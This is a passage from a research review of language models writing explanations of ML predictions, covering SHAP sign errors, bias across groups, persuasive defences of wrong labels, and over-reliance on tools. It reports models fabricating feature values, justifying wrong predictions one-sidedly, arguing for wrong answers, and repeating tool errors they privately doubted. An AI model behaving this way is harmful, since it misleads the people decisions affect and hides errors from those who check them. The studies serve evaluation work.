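Flipped tables are artificial, but correct tables also contain signs that look wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested how narrators handle such signs, using German Credit and three other datasets: a survey of employees in Saudi companies, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of American law students. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset. The narrators had to explain a refused loan, a promotion denied to an employee who seemed likely to leave, compulsory remedial classes, or a law-school rejection.

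The table gives averages over all four datasets, sign accuracy for German Credit alone, and the price the researchers paid per million output tokens.

| Narrator | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, German Credit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | $7.50 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% | $4.00 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% | $0.75 |
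| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% | $0.30 |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% | $0.10 |

The cheap narrators stated at least nine in ten values correctly on every dataset, so copying facts is not their main weakness. On German Credit, however, gpt-4o-mini got signs right only slightly more often than chance.

Having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a "critical" credit history caused 43% of the sign errors on German Credit. All three sound bad, but the predictor treated them as favourable. gpt-4o-mini never described their effect correctly. claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases, which still leaves errors on the features where a reader most needs accuracy.

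The typical plausible falsehood was to present a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which accounted for 86% of all sign errors. The two smallest narrators did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, and claude-sonnet-4-6 did it with 3%. An applicant wrongly told that having no checking account counted against them might open one before applying again, although nothing in the attributions suggests that this would help.

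Rank errors were milder. In 82% of them the narrator had the right three features in the wrong order.

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the narratives and identified two ways the falsehoods arise. Sometimes the narrator reports what it expects instead of what the attributions show, and sometimes it has to give a reason for the decision but cannot find one.

### When expectations override the attributions

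The narratives about the Saudi employees are the clearest case of an expectation influencing what was reported. Having one to five years of work experience reduced the predicted chance of leaving for every employee who had it. gpt-4o-mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. Its stated reason was that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", so an employee with only a few years must be at risk of leaving.

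This is a reasonable belief about employees in general, but the predictor had learned something else from the survey, and the narrator was supposed to report that. On German Credit, the same narrator named the checking account as the most important feature whatever its actual rank.

### When nothing supports the decision

For a third of the Portuguese students, the top three features all pushed the prediction towards passing, yet the narrator had to explain why the school was sending them to remedial classes.

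The study's design probably contributed to this. The researchers chose thresholds to get enough unfavourable predictions, and the threshold for students was a 10% risk of failing. A student with a predicted risk of 15% is over that threshold, but 15% may well be lower than the predictor's base value. If it is, the SHAP values must sum to a negative number by local accuracy, so most of the evidence will favour the student.

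The narrators ministral-14b and mistral-large-2512 often presented students' strengths as risks. Explanations for students who had never failed a class included the line "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The prompt contained both the probability and the threshold, so the narrators could have honestly written that the predictor predicted that the student would pass and that the school had set a very cautious limit.

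gpt-4o-mini sometimes went further and changed the facts. In the Saudi data it replaced an employee's actual value with the value most common among employees who had been promoted, then built a reason around the replacement. Employees who had received job offers from other companies read that they had received few, and that this could be a sign of low confidence in their present job. A sign error leaves the reader with a true fact and a false interpretation, whereas here the fact is false as well. The employee can at least recognise that it is false. Hardly any reader could recognise a reversed sign.

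### How equal treatment produces unequal errors

These errors affect some groups of people more than others, and this can happen even if the narrators are not prejudiced. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied protected attributes, characteristics such as sex, age and race that a lender or employer may not use. Their predictors did not use these attributes, and the researchers stated this in the prompts. They generated narratives under three conditions: with the person's true attributes in the prompt, with none of them, and with one attribute changed and everything else the same.

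If changing a woman's label to "man" changes her narrative, the label affects what the narrator writes. Any difference in quality between the narratives of two people with the same label must come from their other features.

Women and men in the sample differed in work experience: 53% of women had one to five years, compared with 26% of men. As a result, gpt-4o-mini reported the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. A rough calculation shows that one consistent error could account for most of this gap. If experience were the top feature for all of these employees, and the narrator always got its direction wrong for those with one to five years and right for everyone else, it would be correct for 47% of women and 74% of men.

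Accuracy was similarly lower for younger employees, at 34% for those aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, accuracy only changed from 34% to 32%. The narrator made the same mistake about anyone with a short career, and young people and women more often have short careers.

Hiding the protected attributes cannot solve this kind of problem, and it sometimes made it worse, for reasons that are unclear. When the attributes were hidden, gpt-4o-mini replaced the number of outside job offers with a false value in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 when they were visible. The share of correct values in women's narratives fell from 96% to 84%.

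The narratives were not always less faithful for women and younger people. gpt-4o-mini's undue focus on the checking account led to more rank errors for credit applicants aged 30 and over than for younger ones when the prompt left out their ages. In total, Van den Bulck and colleagues report 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, of which 11 concern gpt-4o-mini and none concern claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1. The paper attributes all 19 to plausible falsehoods but lists the cause of six as unclear. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could also have missed smaller differences in the better-performing models.

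The label itself did affect what the narrators mentioned. gpt-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of narratives for Portuguese students in poorer health and in 2% of those for healthier students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a cause of the prediction, even though the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it. When the researchers relabelled healthy students as having bad health, mentions of health rose from 2% to 44%. Sign accuracy cannot catch a false claim that health was a cause, because a feature the predictor never used has no sign to compare.

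Even claude-sonnet-4-6, which reported the signs of attributions most accurately, assured 38% of non-white law applicants but only 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role. This was true, but saying it took up part of the 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 15% of the less important features when the prompt disclosed race, and 28% when it did not.

Labels also affected tone. gpt-4.1 used less positive language for boys than for girls, and relabelling the girls as boys removed the difference. The researchers measured tone by counting words from a list developed for product reviews and did not test whether readers would notice the difference.

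Only the two most expensive narrators showed no significant difference between groups on any measure, and only when the protected attributes were hidden. This is a problem for an organisation that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers, because the small models it could run there make the most errors.

### Stored knowledge and the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the restored signs are a case of a known problem with language models. A model stores information in its parameters during training, and earlier research found that models sometimes rely on this information even when a text in the prompt contradicts it. For example, a model may still answer "Paris" when the prompt contains a passage that gives the wrong capital of France. The researchers also note some indications that better prompts can reduce the problem.

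The comparison fits the work-experience case well, but the passage about France and the model's memory disagree about the same fact, so one of them must be wrong. In the work-experience case, a belief that experienced employees are more loyal does not contradict a table in which short experience counts as favourable, because the table describes only the predictor. A narrator that "corrects" the table treats a description of the predictor as a claim about employees.

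A narrator might do better if its prompt explained that the predictor can behave in ways that make no sense, and that the task is to report what the predictor did. The prompts in these studies explain what SHAP values are, but they also ask why a feature mattered, which encourages the narrator to explain how the world works instead of how the predictor behaved.

Stored knowledge does not explain every misreported attribution. For the students with three favourable features, the prompt required the narrator to justify a decision that the attributions did not support. An instruction to trust the table would not have removed that requirement.

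Requiring a narrative to be coherent can also introduce errors on its own. He and Martens had a second language model review drafts for coherence, and it sometimes suggested reversing a feature's effect to make the text match common sense.

### Newer narrators

He and Martens also tested more recent models on 100 predictions from five datasets, including German Credit and the Portuguese students. The table shows the accuracy of the models' first drafts, before any automatic correction.

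| Narrator | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 99.0% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 98.3% | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.3% | 92.0% | 69.3% |

These sign accuracies are no better than those of the 2024 narrators given correct tables, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ and each model acted as the extractor for its own drafts. A high average is also weak evidence that a narrator followed the table. Most signs in a correct table agree with common sense, so a narrator that ignored the table and wrote what sounded right would still get many of them correct.

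He and Martens examined 31 faulty narratives by an older DeepSeek model and found that the two main causes were one-off slips and effects that ran against common sense. For one student, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left an error of this kind in place even after repeated automatic feedback.

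Another of their experiments suggests that sign errors don't come only from having too many features to cover. When the older DeepSeek model had to cover eight features instead of four, its rank accuracy fell from about 91% to 75%, but its sign accuracy stayed at 96%, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5's extractions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the flipped-sign test on these models, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is the set of three values in German Credit that sound bad but are favourable. The two best narrators there still got these wrong in 6% to 20% of cases, while gpt-4o-mini always got them wrong. Better models will probably make fewer of these errors, but it is too early to assume that they make none.

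### Correcting an absurd table

Restoring a sign is not always helpful. In the flipped-sign test, the narrators' corrections brought the text closer to the predictor's real behaviour because the researchers had corrupted the tables. But a narrator has no way of knowing this. A strange sign may also come from a bug in the software that computes the attributions, from bad training data, like the false 38-year-olds in Kaur and colleagues' charts, or from a surprising but real pattern.

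Suppose a school enters its records of past failures the wrong way round, so the predictor learns to treat failures as a good sign. A narrator that reverses this attribution to fit common sense will tell students that their failures counted against them. The students will find this reasonable, and the school will not discover the mistake. Silently correcting an attribution is therefore a fault even when the correction happens to be accurate, because it removes the clue that would have led someone to check.

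Copying the sign correctly but inventing a reason for it is hardly better than misreporting it. The most useful narrative would report the sign, note that it looks odd, and recommend that someone investigate. The prompts do little to encourage this. Van den Bulck and colleagues require an explanation of why the decision was made and forbid mention of "model internals, algorithms, or training details", which arguably rules out a warning that the predictor may have learned something false. The scoring does not reward a warning either, since a narrative that flags a strange sign gets the same sign accuracy as one that defends it.

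Narratives tend instead to report an effect correctly and then make it sound normal. The claude-sonnet-4-6 narrative about the "critical" credit history, for example, correctly reported the favourable effect, then added that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same history. This figure came from the prompt and was presumably accurate, but it doesn't explain the effect.

Newer narrators sometimes point out that an effect is surprising. In He and Martens' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a draft about a 29-year-old whose below-average age had raised the predicted risk of diabetes, and proposed adding the word "paradoxically". In another case, a student's perfect attendance had lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator reported the direction of the effect correctly, but explained that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". Nothing in the attributions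 supports this explanation, and a reader who accepts it no longer has a reason to ask whether the predictor is wrong.

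## Reasons added to defend a prediction

A narrator can report every attribution correctly and still add its own reasons, as in the perfect attendance example. Some narrators receive no attribution table, only a case and a label such as "refuse", and have to generate every reason. In both situations, the reasons tend to favour the label even when it is wrong.

### Explaining a label and checking it

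"Why did the model refuse this applicant?" can be a question about what led the predictor to its output or about why refusal is the right decision. The first has an answer whether or not the prediction is right, but the second assumes that it is. A narrator given only the label has no information about how the predictor works, so it can only give reasons why refusal is the right decision.

Suppose the narrator receives an application, the label "refuse" and an instruction to explain the label. To follow the instruction it has to justify a refusal, so it looks for facts that support one. It will nearly always find some, because few applicants have a steady job, large savings, a short loan and no debts all at once. It leaves out facts that favour the applicant, or reduces them to a qualification, because they don't help to explain a refusal. The result is a sensible case for refusing the loan,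 but the same procedure would have produced a sensible case for granting it if the label had been "approve".

The reader therefore learns little from how good the case sounds. If E stands for a convincing explanation, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

When a predictor is right three times in four, the odds that a given label is right are 3 to 1. If the narrator can write a convincing explanation for 95% of right labels and 95% of wrong ones, reading such an explanation leaves the odds at 3 to 1. If it could do so for only 30% of wrong labels, a convincing explanation would raise the odds to 9.5 to 1. The same holds for a doctor reading an explanation of why a model labelled a skin lesion harmless.

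The question "Is this label right?" is different because it allows the answer "no." The narrator has to consider the facts on both sides, though it may weigh them badly.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) provides some evidence that language models rarely fail to find an explanation. The researchers gave four models 500 pairs of sentences and asked them to explain each of three possible labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The models could abstain if a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained an average of 3.00 labels per pair, and the fourth explained 2.87. One model sometimes noted that the context did not support the statement, but the researchers found only 17 such notes, compared with about 4,000 explanations from that model.

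Human experts explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. This comparison is biased in the experts' favor, because they explained only the labels they had chosen and nobody asked them to defend the others.

The models did better when Zuo and colleagues asked them to score, from 0 to 1, how well each of their own explanations supported its label. The larger Llama model gave an average of 0.85 when it scored one explanation at a time, but 0.65 when it scored all its explanations for a pair together, including those for rival labels. The average fell for the other three models too. Discarding the low-scoring explanations generally brought the mix of labels closer to the judgments of 100 crowd workers, so the models could identify some of their own weak explanations.

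### Arguing for wrong answers

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the problem. The researchers use "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They took 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions, picked a second-best answer to each, and had language models argue for it. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was with and without the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

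| Explainer | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large, and even that one is hard to interpret. The ratings without an explanation should be about equal across explainers, since the explainer had played no part in them, but they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than GPT-4's whole effect. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement among the raters. Some of the "wrong" answers are also defensible. One explanation argued that trouble is something the government sometimes has too much of, and a reader could reasonably agree.

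The prompts told the models to "convince the audience" that the wrong answer was "definitely correct". In preliminary tests, other prompts had a similar effect as long as they also told the model to convince. The study therefore shows that models would argue for a wrong answer when told to. Ordinary narrators receive a milder instruction, although asking for a "plausible, fluent story" also encourages persuasion somewhat.

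The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasion strategies in the explanations. In the commonsense explanations, 67% to 79% used evidence selectively and 79% to 90% presented the chosen answer as better than the alternatives. Of the explanations for sentence pairs like those in *EVADE*, 92% to 95% reframed the question. In one pair, the first sentence described two boys throwing pebbles into water and the second said the same in fewer words. GPT-4 defended the label "neutral" by arguing that the second sentence was not a comprehensive summary of the first, although the task is only to judge whether it follows from the first.

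These frequencies are weaker evidence about wrong answers than they seem. The researchers' prompts required confidence and a comparison with the other options. The researchers did not run the same search on explanations of right answers, where they expected to find the same strategies. They also used language models as raters, with erratic results. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) lists known biases of such raters, including a preference for longer texts and for output from their own model family.

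Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) added the missing comparison with right answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations. Each group had 25 people, who judged eight answers each and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The share of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

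| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. Their figures are slightly more favorable to the explanations, since acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and only 5 for wrong ones. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the 5-point rise could easily be chance. The apparent benefit of hearing both sides could also easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the problem is hearing only the case for the label. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes, but does not test, prompts that would turn a narrator into a devil's advocate.

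### When narrators object

Language models can also reject a label. *Balanced and Explainable Social Media Analysis for Public Health* (Jiang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses this ability. Versions of BERT, a small language model, were trained to classify social media posts, including one version trained to identify people who reported a diagnosis of social anxiety. GPT-3.5 received the post, BERT's label and the labelling rules, and answered "True" or "False" with a short reason. A "False" answer changed the label, but the prompt advised GPT-3.5 to answer "True" in most uncertain cases.

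| Accuracy | BERT alone | GPT-3.5 checks one kind of label | GPT-3.5 checks every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid diagnosis | 96.7% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Sentiment about therapies | 74.3% | 77.8% | 71.9% |
| Social anxiety | 87.9% | 89.8% | 81.3% |

The veto did harm on all three tasks when it was unrestricted, but helped on two when Jiang and colleagues limited it to one kind of label. GPT-3.5 objected to many correct labels, once on the grounds that "1=1 is False". Such mistakes matter more when the predictor is accurate, because there are few errors for the checker to catch. When BERT gets 96.7% of labels right, a checker that catches every error but rejects 4% of the correct labels will lower the accuracy. Current models would surely reject fewer correct labels than GPT-3.5 did, but they too would lower the accuracy if they rejected more correct labels than wrong ones.

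Language models sometimes question a prediction when they were only asked to explain it. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA to turn attributions into prose for a predictor that labelled film reviews positive or negative. When the predictor was wrong, the language models sometimes detected the error and added comments about the review or the weight of a word. The researchers considered these comments a fault and wrote a prompt forbidding them, which only partly worked. The comments might have been the most useful part for someone deciding whether to trust the prediction.

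Claude's objections were worse because, for some wrong predictions, it described the words that supported the correct sentiment, as if the predictor had been right. The original prompt had not stated the prediction, so Claude apparently used its own reading of the review. When the researchers told it the actual prediction, it changed the sentence about the prediction but left the rest of the explanation as it was, so a reader would have learned nothing about the error. This evidence comes from reading outputs by hand and covers few reviews. The researchers count 480 experiments, but the design they describe, with two reviews of each of four kinds, gives 240.

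A model's explanation of its own answer may also contain signs that the answer is wrong. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 classify texts and explain its choices. Simple word-based classifiers then identified the words in each text that supported or contradicted a label. On news articles, with one of these classifiers, explanations of correct answers included 15% of the top contradicting words, while explanations of wrong answers included 25%. For supporting words, the figures were 53% and 47%. Two other datasets gave similar results.

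Whether the extra contradicting words in explanations of wrong answers are evidence against those answers depends on which label the words contradicted. The paper is inconsistent about this, measuring contradiction in different places against DeepSeek-R1's label, the simple classifier's label and the true label. Suppose a film review praises the photography but pans everything else. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls it positive and cites the word "beautiful", while the simple classifier calls it negative. "Beautiful" contradicts the classifier's label but supports DeepSeek-R1's. If contradiction is measured against the classifier's label, the extra contradicting words are just the arguments for the wrong answer.

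Another of Patil's experiments supports this reading. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on news articles was 87.7% with the contradicting words deleted, compared with 85.4% with random words deleted. If the contradicting words had been evidence against the model's mistakes, deleting them should not have had this effect, because the mistakes would have remained. The asymmetry is probably better evidence of one-sided defence than of hidden doubt.

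*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives firmer evidence that models' explanations of their own answers carry information. When other language models tried to predict a model's behaviour, seeing its explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But an explanation can help someone predict what a model will do next without helping them see that its present answer is wrong.

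### Whether a justification exposes an error

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure that second ability, which they call error verifiability. A rater judges whether an answer is correct, in one condition from the answer alone and in another with the model's justification as well. The verdicts without the justification divide the cases into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that the rater rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). For each group, v is the share of cases that the rater judges correctly with the justification in view. The score is the plain average:

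$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(v_{FP}+v_{TN}+v_{FN}+v_{TP})$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer. The rater's verdicts are 90% accurate, but v is 0 for both groups of wrong answers and 1 for both groups of right ones. The score is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing.

The models wrote the justifications, which were for answers to mathematics and factual questions, and most of the raters were also language models. In a check with human raters, 19 undergraduates correctly judged 83.6% of mathematics answers without a justification and 80.9% with one. When justifications were included, the language models' verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

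Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training. One gained up to 56 percentage points in accuracy on school arithmetic, while its verifiability hardly changed. The raters' success rate on wrong answers they had accepted without a justification fell from 72% to 60% after the stage of training that teaches a model to produce responses people prefer.

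The researchers suggest that this stage makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes the clumsy passages that would have made a reader suspicious. That is plausible, but a better model also gets fewer easy questions wrong, so its remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot however it writes. Dividing the cases by the rater's first verdict only partly corrects for this.

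Rewriting the justifications to be more structured, more professional or simpler didn't help much. All three changes lowered the score on school arithmetic and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Numbering the steps doesn't correct a wrong one, and simplifying may remove the passage that revealed the error. Making the least confident responses sound more uncertain didn't help much either, because the models' confidence often did not reflect their errors.

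Two methods did help, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with alternative answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. A loan narrative has no calculation to recheck, so the equivalent information would have to come from another source, perhaps the predictor's record with similar applicants.

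### From attribution to cause

The reasons that narrators add are often causal, and a SHAP table cannot support them. The savings of the invented applicant, €400, had an attribution of +0.12. A narrator could put this in two ways:

> Your savings of €400 raised the model's estimate of your risk.

> Because you have only €400 saved, you are more likely to miss payments.

The sentence about the model reports what is in the table, but the sentence about missing payments makes a causal claim about the applicant. That claim would be false if, for example, low income caused both the small savings and the missed payments, and the savings themselves made no difference. Savings would still help predict missed payments, because they would indicate who is likely to have a low income. To test the causal claim, the bank would need evidence about what happens to people when their savings change for an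 unrelated reason.

Human researchers also draw conclusions about the data from explanations of a model, for instance that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME, and found such conclusions in 42% of them.

Even the direction can be wrong. For a predictor that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight β and adds up the results, and whose features are independent, the attribution is

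$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$$

Suppose that each extra month of loan term adds half a percentage point to the predicted risk, and the average term is 20 months. A 48-month loan gets an attribution of +14 points and a 12-month loan gets −4. The −4 means only that this loan is shorter than average. Someone who takes it to mean that longer terms lower risk has the relationship backwards. Ragodos and colleagues found in simulations that SHAP values typically failed to match the true effects in the data, even for simple linear relationships. They recommend using SHAP values to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

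Agreement between attribution methods does not establish a cause. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) altered individual features inside a small language model and measured the effects. The attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the measured effects. A small language model is very different from a credit model, but the result is a reason not to treat two similar attribution tables as confirmation of a cause.

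A reason can also be a true cause of a decision and still mislead the person who acts on it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made by systems of fixed rules. One family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family spent down its savings on this advice, it would be refused again because of the home.

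Among explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal that had several, 37% left the applicant without a remedy, because no change to the facts they mentioned could have reversed the decision. The strongest models offered a possible remedy in 92% to 99% of such cases. When Arunkumar V asked language models to judge whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

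### How requests for advice suppress causal caution

Language models can distinguish correlation from cause, but they often leave out the distinction when a user wants advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six findings about companies that had adopted AI, none of which could establish a cause. For example, firms with AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have bought the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. One version of the prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, and the other asked for management advice that the user could present at a meeting.

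A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as reverse causation or the influence of a third factor. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic responses did so, compared with 7% to 18% of the advisory ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, and its scores matched Okumura's in 90% of a sample of 50.

The contrast is partly built into the prompts, because only the academic version included a request for causal scrutiny. Comparing the advisory prompts with one another is more informative. Five of them assumed a course of action, for instance with a question about how to explain the benefits of AI effectively, and only 1 of the 200 responses to these was cautious. The sixth was "How should we judge this?", and 34 of the 40 responses to it were cautious. Okumura noticed this division only afterwards, and a single open question is weak evidence, but the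 pattern resembles the one for fixed labels. In both cases, the models raised doubts when the user had left the conclusion open.

When asked in a follow-up to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", the models changed between 71% and 100% of their incautious responses to cautious ones. A bank could easily add such a request to a narrator's prompt. However, the scores measure only whether a response mentioned the problem, so a model could have added the caveat and still recommended the same course of action.

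## Do language models over-trust algorithms and tools?

Okumura's models usually added the causal caveat when asked. A language model that defends a wrong credit score may similarly be able to see that the score is doubtful, but not say so because no one asked. Or it may defer to the predictor, as people with automation bias defer to software.

Most of the evidence on deference comes from tasks in which a language model makes a decision, such as answering a question, placing a bet or judging a piece of code. Very little comes from writing narratives. The rates of deference in decision tasks don't apply to narratives, because a model writing a narrative has to explain whatever output it receives and can't replace a wrong one with a better answer. The decision studies can still show when a model checks what it receives and whether it tells the user about its doubts.

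### Ratings and bets

People often trust an algorithm less than a human expert even when the algorithm performs better. This is called algorithm aversion, and the opposite tendency is called algorithm appreciation. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models from mid-2024 for both.

To measure stated trust, researchers asked eight language models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. All eight models gave the experts higher ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points.

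To measure revealed trust, researchers showed each model ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the actual outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. In half of the trials, the expert was accurate 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%; in the other half, these rates were reversed. Betting on the better record each time would have meant choosing the expert in half of the trials. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks, and chose it in about 70% of bets on student performance and on criminal reoffending.

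The table converts the regression results of Bo and colleagues into the chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task.

| | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

When the human was better, the smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance. The labels seem to have caused this, because the models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were called algorithms.

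It is unclear why the ratings and the bets disagreed. The models gave their ratings without seeing a performance record, so they could only draw on attitudes in their training text, and the ratings did tend to follow those of human survey respondents from task to task. Betting required comparing two records, and weak models that could not do this had to choose on some other basis, which evidently favoured algorithms. This may be because developers train models to use software tools, but Bo and colleagues did not test that explanation. The two prompts also differed in wording and format, so the disagreement does not necessarily reflect a hidden attitude.

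When the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the bias in the bets was small and statistically borderline (p = 0.06). The stated ratings had moved the other way. They averaged close to neutral, but the models now rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Newer models can judge a predictor by its record, but a narrator's prompt usually doesn't include one.

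### Adopting a tool's output

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) has the set-up most like a narrator's. Wang and Vemuri trained a graph neural network, a model that uses the links between items, to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, could consult the network before classifying each paper. The language model's answers matched the network's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases, it made a single request and did not retrieve another score that flagged papers the network had probably got wrong.

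Much of what Wang and Vemuri call blind deference was sensible. On its own, the language model classified 16% to 42% of papers correctly, depending on how similar a paper was to the ones it was linked to. The network did better in every similarity group, with 30% to 71%. Wang and Vemuri measure how much deference hurt accuracy by comparing the model with an ideal selector that always picks the right answer when one is available, but their own attempts to build a realistic selector brought no overall gain. Ignoring the warning score is a clearer fault, though the prompt only told the model to consult its tools.

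Better evidence of overreliance comes from cases that a model can get right by itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They put plausible errors into the tools' results, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

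| Tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four GPT models that solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided adopted the wrong result they were given on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Adopting a search result can be reasonable because the model's own knowledge may be out of date, but that reason doesn't apply to arithmetic. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, also gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

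In the arithmetic task, the models adopted a wrong number much more often when it came from the code tool than when the user supplied the same output. This is good evidence that the models deferred to the tool, because the problem and the number were the same in both cases. In the other two tasks, the source made little difference.

Yang and colleagues also found cases where a model's written reasoning questioned a result, and even gave the correct value, but its answer repeated the error without a warning. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) similarly reports that models in data-analysis tasks adopted wrong answers after checking them. A narrator that did this would flag a strange prediction in its reasoning but still write a confident letter.

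Some models make up a reason for an impossible result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test of eleven models on data that contained a spatial impossibility. None of them challenged the result. Some relied on a verification tool that checked only whether the times matched, and others explained the problem away with phrases such as "likely in transit".

A model may accept a tool's wrong answer because it lacks the information to object, rather than because it defers to the tool. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant whose tools worked correctly but did not report limits on their searches. In one test, models that were supposed to verify the assistant's answers accepted a wrong one 90 times out of 90, but rejected it every time in another 90 attempts when the tool's output included the missing details.

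### Reassurances and alarms

Models may also check some claims more carefully than others. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in code with the help of notes from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Some notes gave a false assurance that the code contained a safety check it lacked, while others raised a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The model could have verified either claim because the code was in its prompt.

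With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws, compared with 64% when it was given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, because an alarm led the model to look for the check and find it. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven new models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Neither affected one of the models, and the size of the effect varied between samples of code. For deepseek-chat, the loss from false assurances was about 8 points with all its samples combined.

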